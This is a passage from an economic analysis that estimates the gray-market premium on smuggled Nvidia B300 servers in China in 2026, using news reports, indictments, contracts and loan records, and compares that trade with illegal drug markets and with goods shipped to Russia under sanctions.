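Buyers also had to wait several weeks or longer for delivery, according to two of the South China Morning Post's resellers. At the American rental price of $7.19 an hour, a month without a GPU costs roughly $5,200. That is small compared with a premium of more than $200,000, but it is more than half of the premium in late 2025.

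Payment terms in Shenzhen also favor the seller. World Journal, retelling the Washington Post's visit, says some vendors demanded a deposit before letting reporters see a chip. If, for illustration, a buyer pays 30 percent up front and has a one-in-ten chance of losing it, the expected loss is about $12,000 per GPU at December prices.

Apart from configuration, which could go either way, these differences all push the premium on a like-for-like basis above S − L.

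### Whether sellers have the servers

A larger doubt is whether anyone pays these prices. The Washington Post's reporters saw two other Nvidia products in Huaqiangbei, the RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, but could not confirm that any B300 servers were available. Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian account of the visit, makes this distinction. The quotes of $3 million and more from that market are for machines that no reporter inspected.

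The New York Post's unverified listings are no more reliable. Hindustan Times reports that people familiar with the trade warned that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. World Journal retells a Caijing story about a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen after a tip about B300s for sale. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in a lobby, asked around, and learned that they were all middlemen.

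That lobby suggests how quotes can differ from actual sale prices. If forty brokers ask the same few suppliers about one server, the suppliers see forty interested buyers and may raise the price. Each broker then adds a margin before quoting to the next, so a price that reaches a reporter through two or three brokers may be higher than any final buyer would pay. One reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" with him, for both sale and rent. With so little stock, a quoted price may stay the same for weeks because few sales occur to test it.

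The three newspapers' quotes are within 15 percent of each other. The South China Morning Post reported 22 million yuan, and the two American newspapers found prices of 20 million and 23 million in late November. This makes it unlikely that a seller simply made up any of the figures. But sellers also follow each other's prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence of actual sales than it would be if they set prices independently.

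### Court, contract and loan records

Prosecutors in Taiwan linked a profit of $21,205,531 to 74 B300 servers that reached China. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the indictment, says they calculated this figure after deducting the cost of the goods. If it were total sales revenue, each server would have sold for about $287,000, roughly half the American price, which would contradict the high prices reported elsewhere.

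Read that way, the prosecutors' figure is among the best evidence available, because a sale price minus the cost of the goods is almost exactly S − L. The profit is $287,000 per server, or about $35,800 per GPU, and calculating it doesn't require choosing an American price or an exchange rate. If the group paid $500,000 to $550,000 per server, it resold them for about $790,000 to $840,000, or 5.4 to 5.7 million yuan. That fits well with Chinese prices when the manufacturer delivered the servers, in January and March 2026. Prices were then rising from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to the 5.5 to 7 million that traders reported for April.

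It also suggests that the April calculation was roughly right, since $35,800 is somewhat below its range of $44,600 to $59,400 and the price was still rising. However, no court had ruled on the indictment's allegations when the report appeared. The group may also have sold to other traders, in which case the final buyers paid more.

Signed contracts provide a second check. The September 2026 contract that Caijing saw set a price of about 9.1 million yuan per server before tax, or $170,000 per GPU at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That is a premium of about $101,000 per GPU over an American price of $550,000 per server. Spot quotes in the same month were above 15 million yuan per server, a premium of at least $211,000 per GPU. The contract premium was less than half the quoted one, though part of the gap is the usual discount for forward delivery. The Financial Times' 2025 prices, which are also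 based on contracts, support the $20,400 premium given above.

Customs records are less informative about price. In May 2025, a company called Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, according to the Bloomberg report *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* in The Business Times. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the customs code was for computing servers and the declared unit price was $264,108. Bloomberg noted that this was too much for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Hopper chips. If each unit held eight GPUs, the declared price was about $33,000 per GPU. Importers have reasons to declare a low value, and the recipient may have bought from a related company, so $33,000 is more likely to be below S than above it.

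The same investigation found that Chinese lenders accept banned chips as collateral. Shanghai Innovation Bank lent the company Shanghai Shuoyao 96 million yuan ($14 million) against equipment that included a GB300 NVL72 rack, whose 72 GPUs are from the same generation as the B300. Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a model in a public warranty database, so the evidence for this banned product comes from documents rather than a seller's claim.

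Freedom Bunker divides the loan by the rack's 72 GPUs and gets about $194,000 per GPU. The bank lent at most that much against each GPU, because the rack was only part of the pledged equipment. Bloomberg does not itemize the rest, so the rack's share of the loan is unknown.

The price could also be higher than $194,000, because banks usually lend less than their collateral would fetch. Suppose the bank lent half of the collateral's value. If the rack secured the whole loan, the implied value is about $389,000 per GPU, close to the Shenzhen quotes. If it secured half of the loan, the implied value is $194,000, and if it secured a tenth, $39,000, which is less than the American price. Freedom Bunker suggests that the collateral was worth about twice the loan at gray-market prices, but this holds only if the borrower pledged nothing else of value.

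An American server maker sold 32 racks of the previous model, the GB200, to an Indonesian telecoms company for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. That is $3.1 million per rack, or about $43,000 per GPU. Export-control lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with American rules. The GB300 is newer and presumably costs more, but a $14 million loan would still cover the legal price of four GB200 racks. Either the bank valued the rack far above its legal price or the borrower also pledged much other equipment.

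Two more loans are consistent with this evidence but don't establish the price. A finance-leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency lent Shanghai Kezhan 90 million yuan in late 2025. The loan documents describe a GB200 server, and Kezhan also disclosed 32 H200 servers at the same site. If all 33 machines secured the loan, the lender advanced about $390,000 per machine. That is compatible with the $330,000 resellers were asking for an H200 server in January 2026, because the GB200 machine was probably worth much more than the others. Shanghai Innovation Bank also lent 200 million yuan to a sister company of Shuoyao against servers with Hopper chips, but Bloomberg does not say how many.

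Other documents show that banned servers reach users but do not give a usable purchase price. Ferreira, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that procurement records of Chinese public institutions include orders for banned hardware. A public order is stronger evidence of demand than an online listing, but it does not prove that the supplier delivered. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of language models, to rent 32 B300 servers inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents, which Bloomberg obtained.

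### A range for December 2026

If the quote of 22 million yuan excludes tax, the premium on a B300 in early December 2026 was between $250,000 and $340,000 per GPU, depending on the American price and the exchange rate. If it includes tax, the range is $200,000 to $295,000. A working range of $225,000 to $335,000 covers most of both. Over that range, the price ratio varies from about 2.5 to nearly 6, so the ratio is less reliable here than the premium.

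This range may be too high for several reasons. The prices are asking prices, and each 10 percent a buyer negotiates off lowers the premium by about $40,000. Quotes that pass through several brokers include margins that a well-connected buyer can avoid. A buyer willing to order ahead would probably pay much less. If contracts for later delivery still cost about two-thirds of the spot price, as in September, and included tax, the premium would be about $177,000 against an American price of $550,000. That estimate is very rough because it applies the discount from one contract to a market three months later.

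Other errors would make the range too low. The gray-market server comes without a warranty, and the buyer often has to wait for it and put down a risky deposit. Together these could add tens of thousands of dollars to the effective price. If prices outside China are falling, L would be lower than the listings suggest, which would also widen the gap.

The errors in the first group are probably larger, so the true premium is more likely in or below the lower half of the range than in the upper half. The highest B300 premium that a publicly reported contract supports is still September's $101,000 per GPU.

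## What makes up the price of a smuggled server

The price of a smuggled server has to cover the hardware, payments to everyone who helped, and losses from servers and payments that go missing on the way. The rest is the seller's profit. The September 2026 contract that Caijing saw is a useful example because its price and penalties are both public. The buyer agreed to pay 10.3 million yuan (about $1.54 million), including tax, for an eight-GPU B300 server.

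The American factory price was about $550,000, or 36 percent of the contract price. China's value-added tax was 1.18 million yuan ($177,000), another 11.5 percent. That leaves about $810,000, just over half the price, for brokers, freight, financing, seizures, the risk of prison and profit. The remainder would be $960,000 if the American price were $400,000, Thubron's figure, or $590,000 if it were $770,000, the cheapest December listing that Freedom Bunker cites.

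Traders negotiate over who pays the tax. In early September Zhang Yilin, the courier who had moved two B300 servers that spring, helped arrange a sale of AMD servers, which are also under export restrictions. The tax was 13 percent, but the seller would pay only 10, and it took several phone calls to settle the remaining three points. On a B300 server at the contract price, three points come to about $41,000.

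### Brokers and insiders

Zhou Zijie, the middleman who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen, proposed a finder's fee of 5,000 USDT per server. USDT is a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, so the fee was about $5,000, or 0.3 percent of the September contract price. His financier agreed, but Zhou never closed a sale.

A broker's fee is small partly because anyone with a phone can become a broker. Caijing found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners in the trade. Zhang told the magazine that server owners cannot easily tell real customers from competitors or from people who might report them, and that each extra broker puts one more person between the owner and those people. Even four brokers at $5,000 each would add only 1.3 percent to the price. Dealers who buy and resell servers take much more, but nobody has published their margins.

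The people who do the work may know little about what the servers are worth. The friend who hired Zhang told him they were worth 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each, so Zhang planned to keep about 10,000 yuan for himself. He learned their real value only later, and after expenses he had lost money.

In the case of the 130 B300 servers, Taiwanese prosecutors say two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary received performance bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000, according to Lianhe Zaobao. That is about $1,100 per server, and it did not come from the Chinese buyers. A distributor's general manager expected about $190,000 and received about $5,000, according to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a Taiwanese report on the indictment. Prosecutors also accuse three men of taking nearly NT$40 million (about $1.3 million) from the distributor by billing it for installation work that nobody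 did, as UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* reports. That is about $10,000 per server.

### Financing and failed deals

Sellers often buy with other people's money, and whoever provides it will want a return. Hao Global, the company at the center of the $160 million case that the Justice Department revealed in December 2025, had "virtually no assets or resources", a US attorney said. More than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China paid for its purchases, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). In the Taiwanese case, the distributor advanced the purchase money. At an assumed interest rate of 20 percent a year, borrowing $550,000 for ten weeks costs about $21,000.

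Failed deals cost more. One defendant in a case that American prosecutors brought in March 2026 had ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he paid more than $20 million in advance, but the sale fell through when a further review could not verify the customer. A later order for 500 servers also failed. The Taiwanese group had to find another buyer for its first two servers because the original one could not pay.

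Buyers can also lose their payments. Zhang once helped a company buy memory chips worth more than 8 million yuan. The money went to an intermediary, who emptied his Hong Kong account and left for another country. The company bore the loss because it had authorized the transfer.

### Seizure

If authorities seize a share p of the servers in transit, a seller has to buy 1 ÷ (1 − p) servers for each one delivered. The extra cost per delivered server is

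L × p ÷ (1 − p),

where L here is the legal price of the whole server. At $550,000, losing one server in ten adds about $61,000 to the cost of each delivered server, and losing one in four adds about $183,000.

A seller with no other costs breaks even when p equals 1 − L/S, where S is the selling price before tax. The break-even rate is about 60 percent for the September contract and about 35 percent for the Taiwanese case, where the group made a profit of $287,000 on each of the 74 servers it delivered. Customs stopped the other 56 servers, 43 percent of the total. They had cost $500,000 to $550,000 each, or $28 million to $31 million in all, which is more than the $21.2 million profit on the delivered servers. The scheme therefore lost money if the stopped servers were a total loss. The group may have recovered part of their value, or the distributor that advanced the money may have borne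 the loss.

American cases also involve heavy losses. Officials said they kept about $100 million worth of Hao Global's chips from going overseas. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, 400 A100s reached China, but law enforcement stopped two other attempts, which involved H100s and H200s. Nobody outside the trade knows the overall loss rate, but these cases overstate it, because schemes that lose their shipments are more likely to end up in court. By contrast, Supermicro servers worth at least $510 million reached China in a few weeks in spring 2025, nearly a year before the arrests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

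### Punishment

Conspiring to violate American export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The three Supermicro defendants also face two conspiracy charges with maximums of five years each. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Taiwanese prosecutors asked for shorter terms, totaling 27.5 years for seven defendants.

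Estimating the cost of prison risk per server requires assumptions. Suppose each person in the Taiwanese case would have wanted $500,000 for each year in prison and expected a one-in-four chance of serving the sentence that prosecutors later sought. Their total compensation would be about $3.4 million, or $26,000 for each of the 130 servers. If they had been certain of serving those sentences, it would be $106,000 per server.

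Compensation for the risk of prison costs much less per server in a larger scheme, because prison sentences don't grow in proportion to the number of servers. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, or roughly 8,300 at an assumed $300,000 each. If each of the three defendants expected to serve 30 years, compensation at the same rate would come to $5,400 per server.

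Fines grow with sales. In February 2026 BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegal exports worth $126 million. A 5 percent chance of a similar penalty, at twice the value of the goods, would add an expected cost of $55,000 to the sale of a $550,000 server. That cost matters much less to a shell company with no assets to seize than to an established manufacturer.

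The insiders' bonuses suggest that some people in the trade saw little risk. Prosecutors want five years in prison for the manager who received $84,000. Someone who valued a year of freedom at $500,000 would take that money only if they thought the chance of serving the full term was below about 3 percent. The managers may also have given the risk little thought.

### When breaking a contract pays

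Sellers can also raise their profits by reselling a server they have already promised to a buyer. Under the September contract, a seller who does this owes the buyer a refund plus a 30 percent penalty. Ignoring interest and tax, reselling is therefore more profitable when the spot price is above 1.3 times the forward price.

In Zhou's example of a 7-million-yuan contract, the threshold is 9.1 million yuan, well below the server's value of 13 million on arrival. The penalty would have to be at least 86 percent of the contract price to remove the temptation.

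A seller could profit by breaking the September contract if the server would sell elsewhere for more than 13.4 million yuan. Spot quotes had already passed 15 million that month, so the penalty was too small from the start to deter a seller who could get the spot price. By October 10, within the delivery period, quotes had passed 17 million yuan. A seller with a server to deliver could then have gained at least 3.6 million yuan ($540,000) by breaking the contract, before tax and interest.

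The penalty for late delivery is only 5 percent, or 515,000 yuan. A seller could sell the server to someone else and tell the buyer it was delayed, and the buyer might struggle to prove otherwise. The seller would still owe the buyer a server, though, and buying a replacement while prices are rising could cost more than the sale earned.

### What the gap between forward and spot prices measures

In September, a server in stock cost at least 15 million yuan, 4.7 million ($700,000) more than the contract price for delivery in four to eight weeks. The wait accounts for little of the gap. Renting a B300 server for six weeks would cost about 260,000 yuan at the monthly rate of 190,000 yuan that Reuters reported in The Standard in April. Interest on the contract price, at 20 percent a year, would add about 240,000, leaving 4.2 million yuan that the wait doesn't account for.

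Much of the rest may reflect the chance that the server never arrives. Suppose the forward buyer loses the whole payment with probability p and otherwise receives a server worth the spot price. The buyer is indifferent between the two deals when

10.3 + 0.5 = 15 × (1 − p),

in millions of yuan, which gives p = 28 percent. If the buyer expects to recover half the payment after a default, p is 43 percent.

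This explanation works only if buyers doubt they could collect the refund and 30 percent penalty the contract promises. A buyer who collected both would get back 13.4 million yuan on a payment of 10.3 million, so buyers would profit from a default and would not need a discount to accept the risk.

The 28 percent figure is rough. The true probability would be lower if forward orders got bulk discounts or if spot quotes were above actual sale prices. It would be higher if buyers expected prices to keep rising, because they would then value the delivered server at more than 15 million yuan.

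Sellers earn the gap because their server has already arrived, so authorities can no longer seize it in transit. When the server comes from a broken forward contract, the gap goes to the people who make such contracts risky.

### The remaining margin

The following breakdown uses the price in the September contract and the assumptions above.

| Component | Amount per server | Basis |
|---|---|---|
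| Hardware at the American price | $550,000 | Caijing |
| Value-added tax | $177,000 | 13 percent, within the contract price |
| One finder's fee | $5,000 | Zhou's proposal |
| Financing | $21,000 | Assumes 20 percent a year for ten weeks |
| Seizure losses | $61,000 | Assumes a loss of one server in ten |
| Risk of prison | $26,000 | Assumes a one-in-four chance of the sentences sought in Taiwan |
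| Freight, other intermediaries and profit | $697,000 | Remainder |
| Total | $1,537,000 | Contract price |

Under less favorable assumptions, such as smugglers losing one server in four and being certain to go to prison, the last line is still about $495,000. Some of that money may go to suppliers outside China who charge more than the factory price. The rest is profit for whoever controls the servers.

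Earlier margins were much smaller. In October 2026 the Justice Department accused the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Prosecutors say the company received more than $176 million in 2024, but the margin can't be calculated without a matching cost.

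The April 2024 shipment described earlier is a rough comparison, at no more than $412,000 for eight chips. If those were H100s, that price was at most about $131,000 per server more than Earthmade paid. By July 2025, sellers of B200 servers could make more than $100,000 per sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The Taiwanese group cleared $287,000 per server in early 2026, before counting the servers it lost.

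Neither the Earthmade nor the Supermicro announcement gives a commission or the price the final Chinese customers paid. For the $170 million order, prosecutors cite a message in which one defendant called the business "lucrative" and expected millions of dollars in profit per order, which could be a thin margin on an order of that size.

### Do prices repay risk?

Reuter and Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986), the classic economic account of illegal markets, argues that drug prices mainly compensate sellers for the risks of prison, seizure and violence. As *Limited Rationality and Supply Reduction* (2003) summarizes it, the argument starts from the premise that people sell drugs mainly to make money. If sellers earned more than enough to cover their costs and risks, newcomers would enter and push the price down. If they earned too little to cover them, some would leave and the price would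 rise.

Parts of this theory fit the server trade well. Reuter and Kleiman point out that many of a drug dealer's risks come from other people in the trade, and the traders in Caijing's reporting likewise worry about broken contracts and stolen payments as well as seizure. Many newcomers have also become brokers, and most of them earn nothing, as the theory predicts.

The theory applies less well to the people who control the servers. Newcomers can easily become brokers, but they cannot easily get more B300s, because Nvidia and Supermicro vet buyers and limit what each can order. In the Taiwanese case, the group needed Nvidia's approval before it could buy anything. When demand rises faster than supply, owners can charge far more than enough to compensate for their risks, because few competitors can undercut them.

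The two trades also differ in how much the goods cost before smuggling. In the drug trade, the import price is a small part of the retail price, so Reuter and Kleiman expected greater risks for importers to have only modest effects on what users pay. A server already costs hundreds of thousands of dollars before it is smuggled, so each seizure is a large loss, and a higher seizure rate could raise the price of servers much more than that of cocaine.

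Later research gives another reason for caution. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, found that an American drug dealer's risk of prison rose at least fivefold while cocaine and heroin prices fell. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition raises prices far above legal levels, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. They warned that the studies were few and had serious problems.

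In late 2025, a B300 server cost only about $70,000 more in China than in the United States, so prohibition alone did not raise the price far above the legal level. That margin had to cover the risk of seizure and prison, financing, and possibly tax, and sellers still found the trade worthwhile. Prosecutions since then have probably made the trade riskier, but risk alone would explain the price in the September contract only if the compensation sellers need had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Most of the increase is more likely profit from scarcity, which sellers could lose without leaving the trade.

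## What the price reveals about buyers' willingness to pay

If most of the late-2026 premium was profit from scarcity, its size depended on how much buyers would pay, so it is partial evidence of their willingness to pay. The strength of that evidence depends on who was buying and what else they could have bought.

### The marginal buyer

A buyer's willingness to pay, V, is the highest price per GPU that the buyer would pay rather than go without the chip. Anyone who buys at the gray-market price S has a V of at least S, while anyone who doesn't buy either has a lower V or faces some other barrier, such as fear of American sanctions. The marginal buyer would drop out if the price rose slightly.

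The marginal buyer values a chip at about its gray-market price, so V is about equal to S. Without the export ban, that buyer would pay the legal price L, so the most they would pay to get around the ban is V − L, which is about equal to the premium, S − L. Every other buyer would pay at least that much, and some might pay many times more.

V also depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose a company would earn $400,000 from a smuggled GPU over its life, or $250,000 from a Chinese-made chip after subtracting that chip's price. The company would pay at most $150,000 for the smuggled GPU. If the Chinese chip became unavailable, V would rise to $400,000, even though the smuggled GPU would be no more useful.

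### Five buyers and two levels of supply

Suppose a GPU's legal price is $70,000 and five buyers want one each. Smugglers have already brought in a fixed number and charge the highest single price at which they can sell them all.

| Buyer | V | V − L | Four GPUs for sale, S = $120,000 | Two GPUs for sale, S = $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | $330,000 | Buys | Buys |
| B | $250,000 | $180,000 | Buys | Only just buys |
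| C | $180,000 | $110,000 | Buys | Stays out |
| D | $120,000 | $50,000 | Only just buys | Stays out |
| E | $80,000 | $10,000 | Stays out | Stays out |

With four GPUs for sale, the premium is $50,000, which is what D would pay to get around the ban but less than a sixth of what A would pay. With two GPUs for sale, the premium more than triples to $180,000, even though each buyer values the chip the same as before.

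A demand curve shows how many chips buyers would take at each price. Each level of supply gives one point on the curve, such as four chips at $120,000 or two at $250,000. Neither point gives the average V, which is $237,500 for the four buyers at $120,000. If A's V were $2 million, that average would rise to $637,500, but the price would still be $120,000.

Estimating the average V of those who buy would require knowing how quickly buyers drop out as the price rises. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity were −2 at every price, the average would be twice the price. If it were −1.5, the average would be three times the price. The less demand responds to price, the further the average exceeds what buyers pay.

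Real evidence on smuggled chips is thinner than in this example. Journalists report prices, but nobody outside the trade knows how many servers are sold, so even the one point on the demand curve lacks a quantity. The lower bound also applies only to completed sales. If a trader asks $3 million for a server and nobody buys it, that price is an upper bound on V for everyone who refused.

The September 2026 contract is the best-documented lower bound on what buyers will pay for a B300. The buyer was willing to pay at least $101,000 per GPU more than the American price, and probably more for a server that was certain to arrive. But if the buyer was a trader planning to resell the servers, the contract reflects the expected resale price, not the value of using them.

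### When the price stops at the cost of smuggling

The example assumes a fixed number of GPUs. If smugglers could instead deliver as many as buyers want for $85,000 each, including the hardware, competition would push the price down to $85,000. The same four buyers would buy, but the premium would be only $15,000, although even D would have paid $35,000 more.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, analyzed this kind of market, with illegal drugs as their example. They assume that many suppliers with the same costs compete, and that a supplier who gets caught loses the goods and pays a penalty. Applied to chips, their formula for the price is

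S = (L + A + p × F) ÷ (1 − p),

where A is what the smuggler spends per GPU on avoiding the authorities, including the extra cost of working illegally, p is the probability of getting caught, and F is the punishment per GPU, expressed in money. Spending more on A lowers p, and smugglers choose the amount that makes the total cost lowest.

Suppose L is $68,750, A is $5,000, p is one in ten and F is $50,000. The price is then $87,500 and the premium is $18,750. About $5,000 of the premium pays for avoidance, $8,200 for lost goods and $5,600 for punishment. V doesn't appear in the formula, so if every buyer's V doubled, smugglers would sell more GPUs at the same price.

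The premium in the B300 market of late 2025 was at most about $8,750 per GPU, which may mean that smuggling was cheap and supply was adequate. It doesn't suggest that Chinese buyers would have gone without the servers if the price had risen by another $10,000 per GPU.

Becker and colleagues first assume that every smuggler has the same costs, which is unrealistic, and they relax this assumption later in the paper. When costs differ, the price must cover the costs of the highest-cost supplier the market still needs, and suppliers with lower costs keep the difference as profit. A premium is then a poor guide to the typical smuggler's costs as well as to the typical buyer's V.

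They also consider a single seller or a cartel, which would set a price above cost by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand. A cartel facing a constant elasticity of −1.5, for example, would charge three times its cost. They doubt that a cartel controls the drug trade, because most estimates put the elasticity of drug demand at around −0.5, and a cartel would keep raising its price if demand fell so little in response. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for smuggled GPUs. Shenzhen has so many brokers that a single cartel is unlikely, but a few people may still control most of the servers.

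Buyers of smuggled servers also go without a warranty and risk American sanctions. Becker and colleagues use "full price" for the purchase price plus the inconvenience and legal risk to the user. If these burdens are equivalent to another $40,000 per GPU, someone who pays $375,000 for a chip must expect at least $415,000 of value from it. The gray-market price therefore understates what a working chip is worth, even to the marginal buyer.

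### When renting is cheaper than buying

Buyers won't pay much more for a chip than it would cost to rent the same computing power. GZERO Media reported that renting eight A100s in 2024 cost $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. At those rates, renting one GPU continuously for three years would have cost about $19,700 in China and $32,900 in the United States.

A Chinese company that could rent at that rate had little reason to pay more than $19,700 for an A100 it planned to use for three years, even if it expected to earn ten times that amount from the chip. The limit was probably lower, because an owner also pays for electricity and space, which rent normally covers.

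The chips rented for $4 an hour less in China than in the United States. Treating that difference as the value of evading the export ban would imply, absurdly, that the ban made Chinese users want the chips less. It is safer to conclude that everyone who rented in China valued an hour at $6 or more, and that some of them would presumably have paid the American rate.

Plentiful supply may explain the low rent, since an operator whose chips are already installed will accept any rent that covers its running costs rather than leave them idle. But Chinese demand for computing power may have been weak in 2024, in which case the last renter's V was low. We can't tell weak demand from plentiful supply by the rent alone.

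By December 2026, American rental rates no longer limited what Chinese buyers would pay. Freedom Bunker calculates that the $3 million price of one B300 server in China would cover about 52,000 hours, or six years, of renting eight B300s in the United States. Three years of American rent would come to about $189,000 per GPU, half the asking price in China. The Chinese price made sense only for buyers who couldn't rent on American terms or who needed to own the machine, perhaps to protect confidential data.

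The November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad had closed off renting as an alternative to buying, which probably explains part of the December premium.

Buyers had other options. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign reporting, relays resellers' accounts that customers who couldn't find a B300 had to settle for an H200, H100 or A100. Buyers could also wait, since President Trump has said Washington might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is available. A company that believed him would pay less for a smuggled server today, especially if it expected to use the server for longer than the wait.

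### Indonesian rubber and coffee

A premium can also change sharply because a government changes its rules. *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) studies such a case in Indonesia, where traders in the 1950s and 1960s smuggled out large quantities of rubber, copra and coffee to avoid export taxes and other trade restrictions.

Pitt noticed that exporters often paid more for rubber inside Indonesia than they could earn by exporting it legally, a gap he called the price disparity. Firms seemed to lose money on legal shipments but kept making them. He reasoned that a trading firm with very few registered exports would attract the authorities' attention, so legal shipments made smuggling cheaper. Competition then pushed the domestic price to the average return across legal and smuggled goods. If a ton earned 100 legally and 200 when smuggled, and half of the rubber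 went each way, the domestic price would be about 150, before any losses from smuggling.

From 1955 to 1964, the domestic price of rubber averaged almost 37 percent above the legal return. The gap was about 95 percent in the last quarter of 1961 and less than 2 percent three quarters later. For coffee, the gap rose from 40–45 percent in 1960 and 1961 to more than 200 percent in 1962, when Indonesia joined the International Coffee Organization and accepted an export quota.

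Pitt attributes the jump in coffee to the quota and to customs officers who probably had less reason to enforce the rules. Once the quota was full, stopping a smuggled shipment could not turn it into a legal, taxable one. Foreign demand is an unlikely cause because the calculation already accounts for the world price.

Chips move in the opposite direction, into the restricted country, so easier smuggling lowers their domestic price instead of raising it, but the price is just as hard to interpret. Pitt concluded that a price disparity proves that smuggling exists but not how much, because nobody can observe how costs vary with the quantity smuggled. He could estimate the quantity only by assuming that this relationship stayed the same over time, which gave 262,000 tons of rubber for 1960, or 41 percent of the total trade. That assumption would be hard to defend for chips, given how often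 Washington has changed its rules since 2022.

### Markups on goods shipped to Russia

Western governments restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and researchers have since used customs records to measure how much more Russia pays. These records cover actual shipments, so they are better evidence than traders' quotes.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research center CEPII, compares what Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same origin, before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's import prices rose by 13 percent on average and by 22 percent for goods from countries that did not impose sanctions. For strategic products, which are those on a list of items Russia uses in its weapons, they rose by 122 percent. Russia's imports of most strategic products from non-sanctioning countries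 grew enough to replace what it had lost.

Higher transport and insurance costs accounted for about 3 percentage points of the average increase. Switching suppliers didn't explain the rise, because Russia's new suppliers were cheaper than its old ones. Rerouting Western goods through third countries didn't explain it either. Emlinger and Lefebvre didn't observe exporters' profit margins, but after ruling out the other causes, they conclude that exporters mainly raised them.

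*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses individual customs records that include brand names. After the sanctions on Russia, prices of Western-brand goods rose by about 25 percent more than those of similar goods from neutral brands, and the gap was larger for technology with both civilian and military uses. Intermediaries also charged higher markups on brands whose owners had taken a firmer stand against selling to Russia.

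Chupilkin and colleagues doubt that importers used market power to charge Russian customers the most those customers would pay, because importing became less concentrated under sanctions. This does not necessarily contradict Emlinger and Lefebvre, whose explanation concerns the foreign exporters, because competing Russian importers can all face the same high price from abroad.

The choice of comparison matters even more in a study from the KSE Institute, a think tank at the Kyiv School of Economics. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) examine 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its war. In 2025, Russia paid China about 300 percent more for these goods than China's other customers did. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily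 on method, and they do not claim that export controls caused the premium, part of which existed in 2021.

The closest parallel to GPUs comes from the trade-credit insurer Atradius, which found that chips from the American manufacturers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments became 2.2 and 2.6 times as expensive for Russia between 2021 and 2023.

| Goods | Approximate price ratio | Basis of comparison | Source |
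|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from non-sanctioning countries | 1.2 | Same goods sold elsewhere, before and after the invasion | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Strategic products | 2.2 | Same goods sold elsewhere, before and after the invasion | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Western-brand goods | 1.25 | Similar goods from neutral brands | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| War-critical goods from China, 2025 | 4 | Prices paid by China's other customers | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
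| War-critical goods from all suppliers | Under 1.5 | World price | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Analog Devices and Texas Instruments chips, 2023 | 2.2–2.6 | 2021 price | Atradius |

Russia's military would presumably pay many times the normal price for an inexpensive component that a missile can't work without. Yet Russia paid its non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price for one group of goods on the list, which includes wireless and satellite-navigation electronics. Some of the discount may reflect lower quality, since customs data don't distinguish good versions of a product from poor ones. Even so, V was almost certainly high, and the premium was low or negative because Russia could buy from several places.

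Before the war, by contrast, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools from countries that later imposed sanctions. After it switched to buying from China, the premium rose quickly and settled near 300 percent in 2025, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock, who say Russia had little or no alternative. The December 2026 price ratio for the B300, between 2.5 and 6, is in a similar range, and Chinese buyers had also lost most of their other sources.

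A high ratio is stronger evidence of a high V for GPUs than for cheap components. If the price of a $10 chip in a missile quintuples, the missile costs only $40 more. GPUs account for much of the cost of an AI data center, so a fivefold price would make many owners reconsider the whole project, and those who still buy must expect a great deal from the hardware.

### Buyers missing from the market

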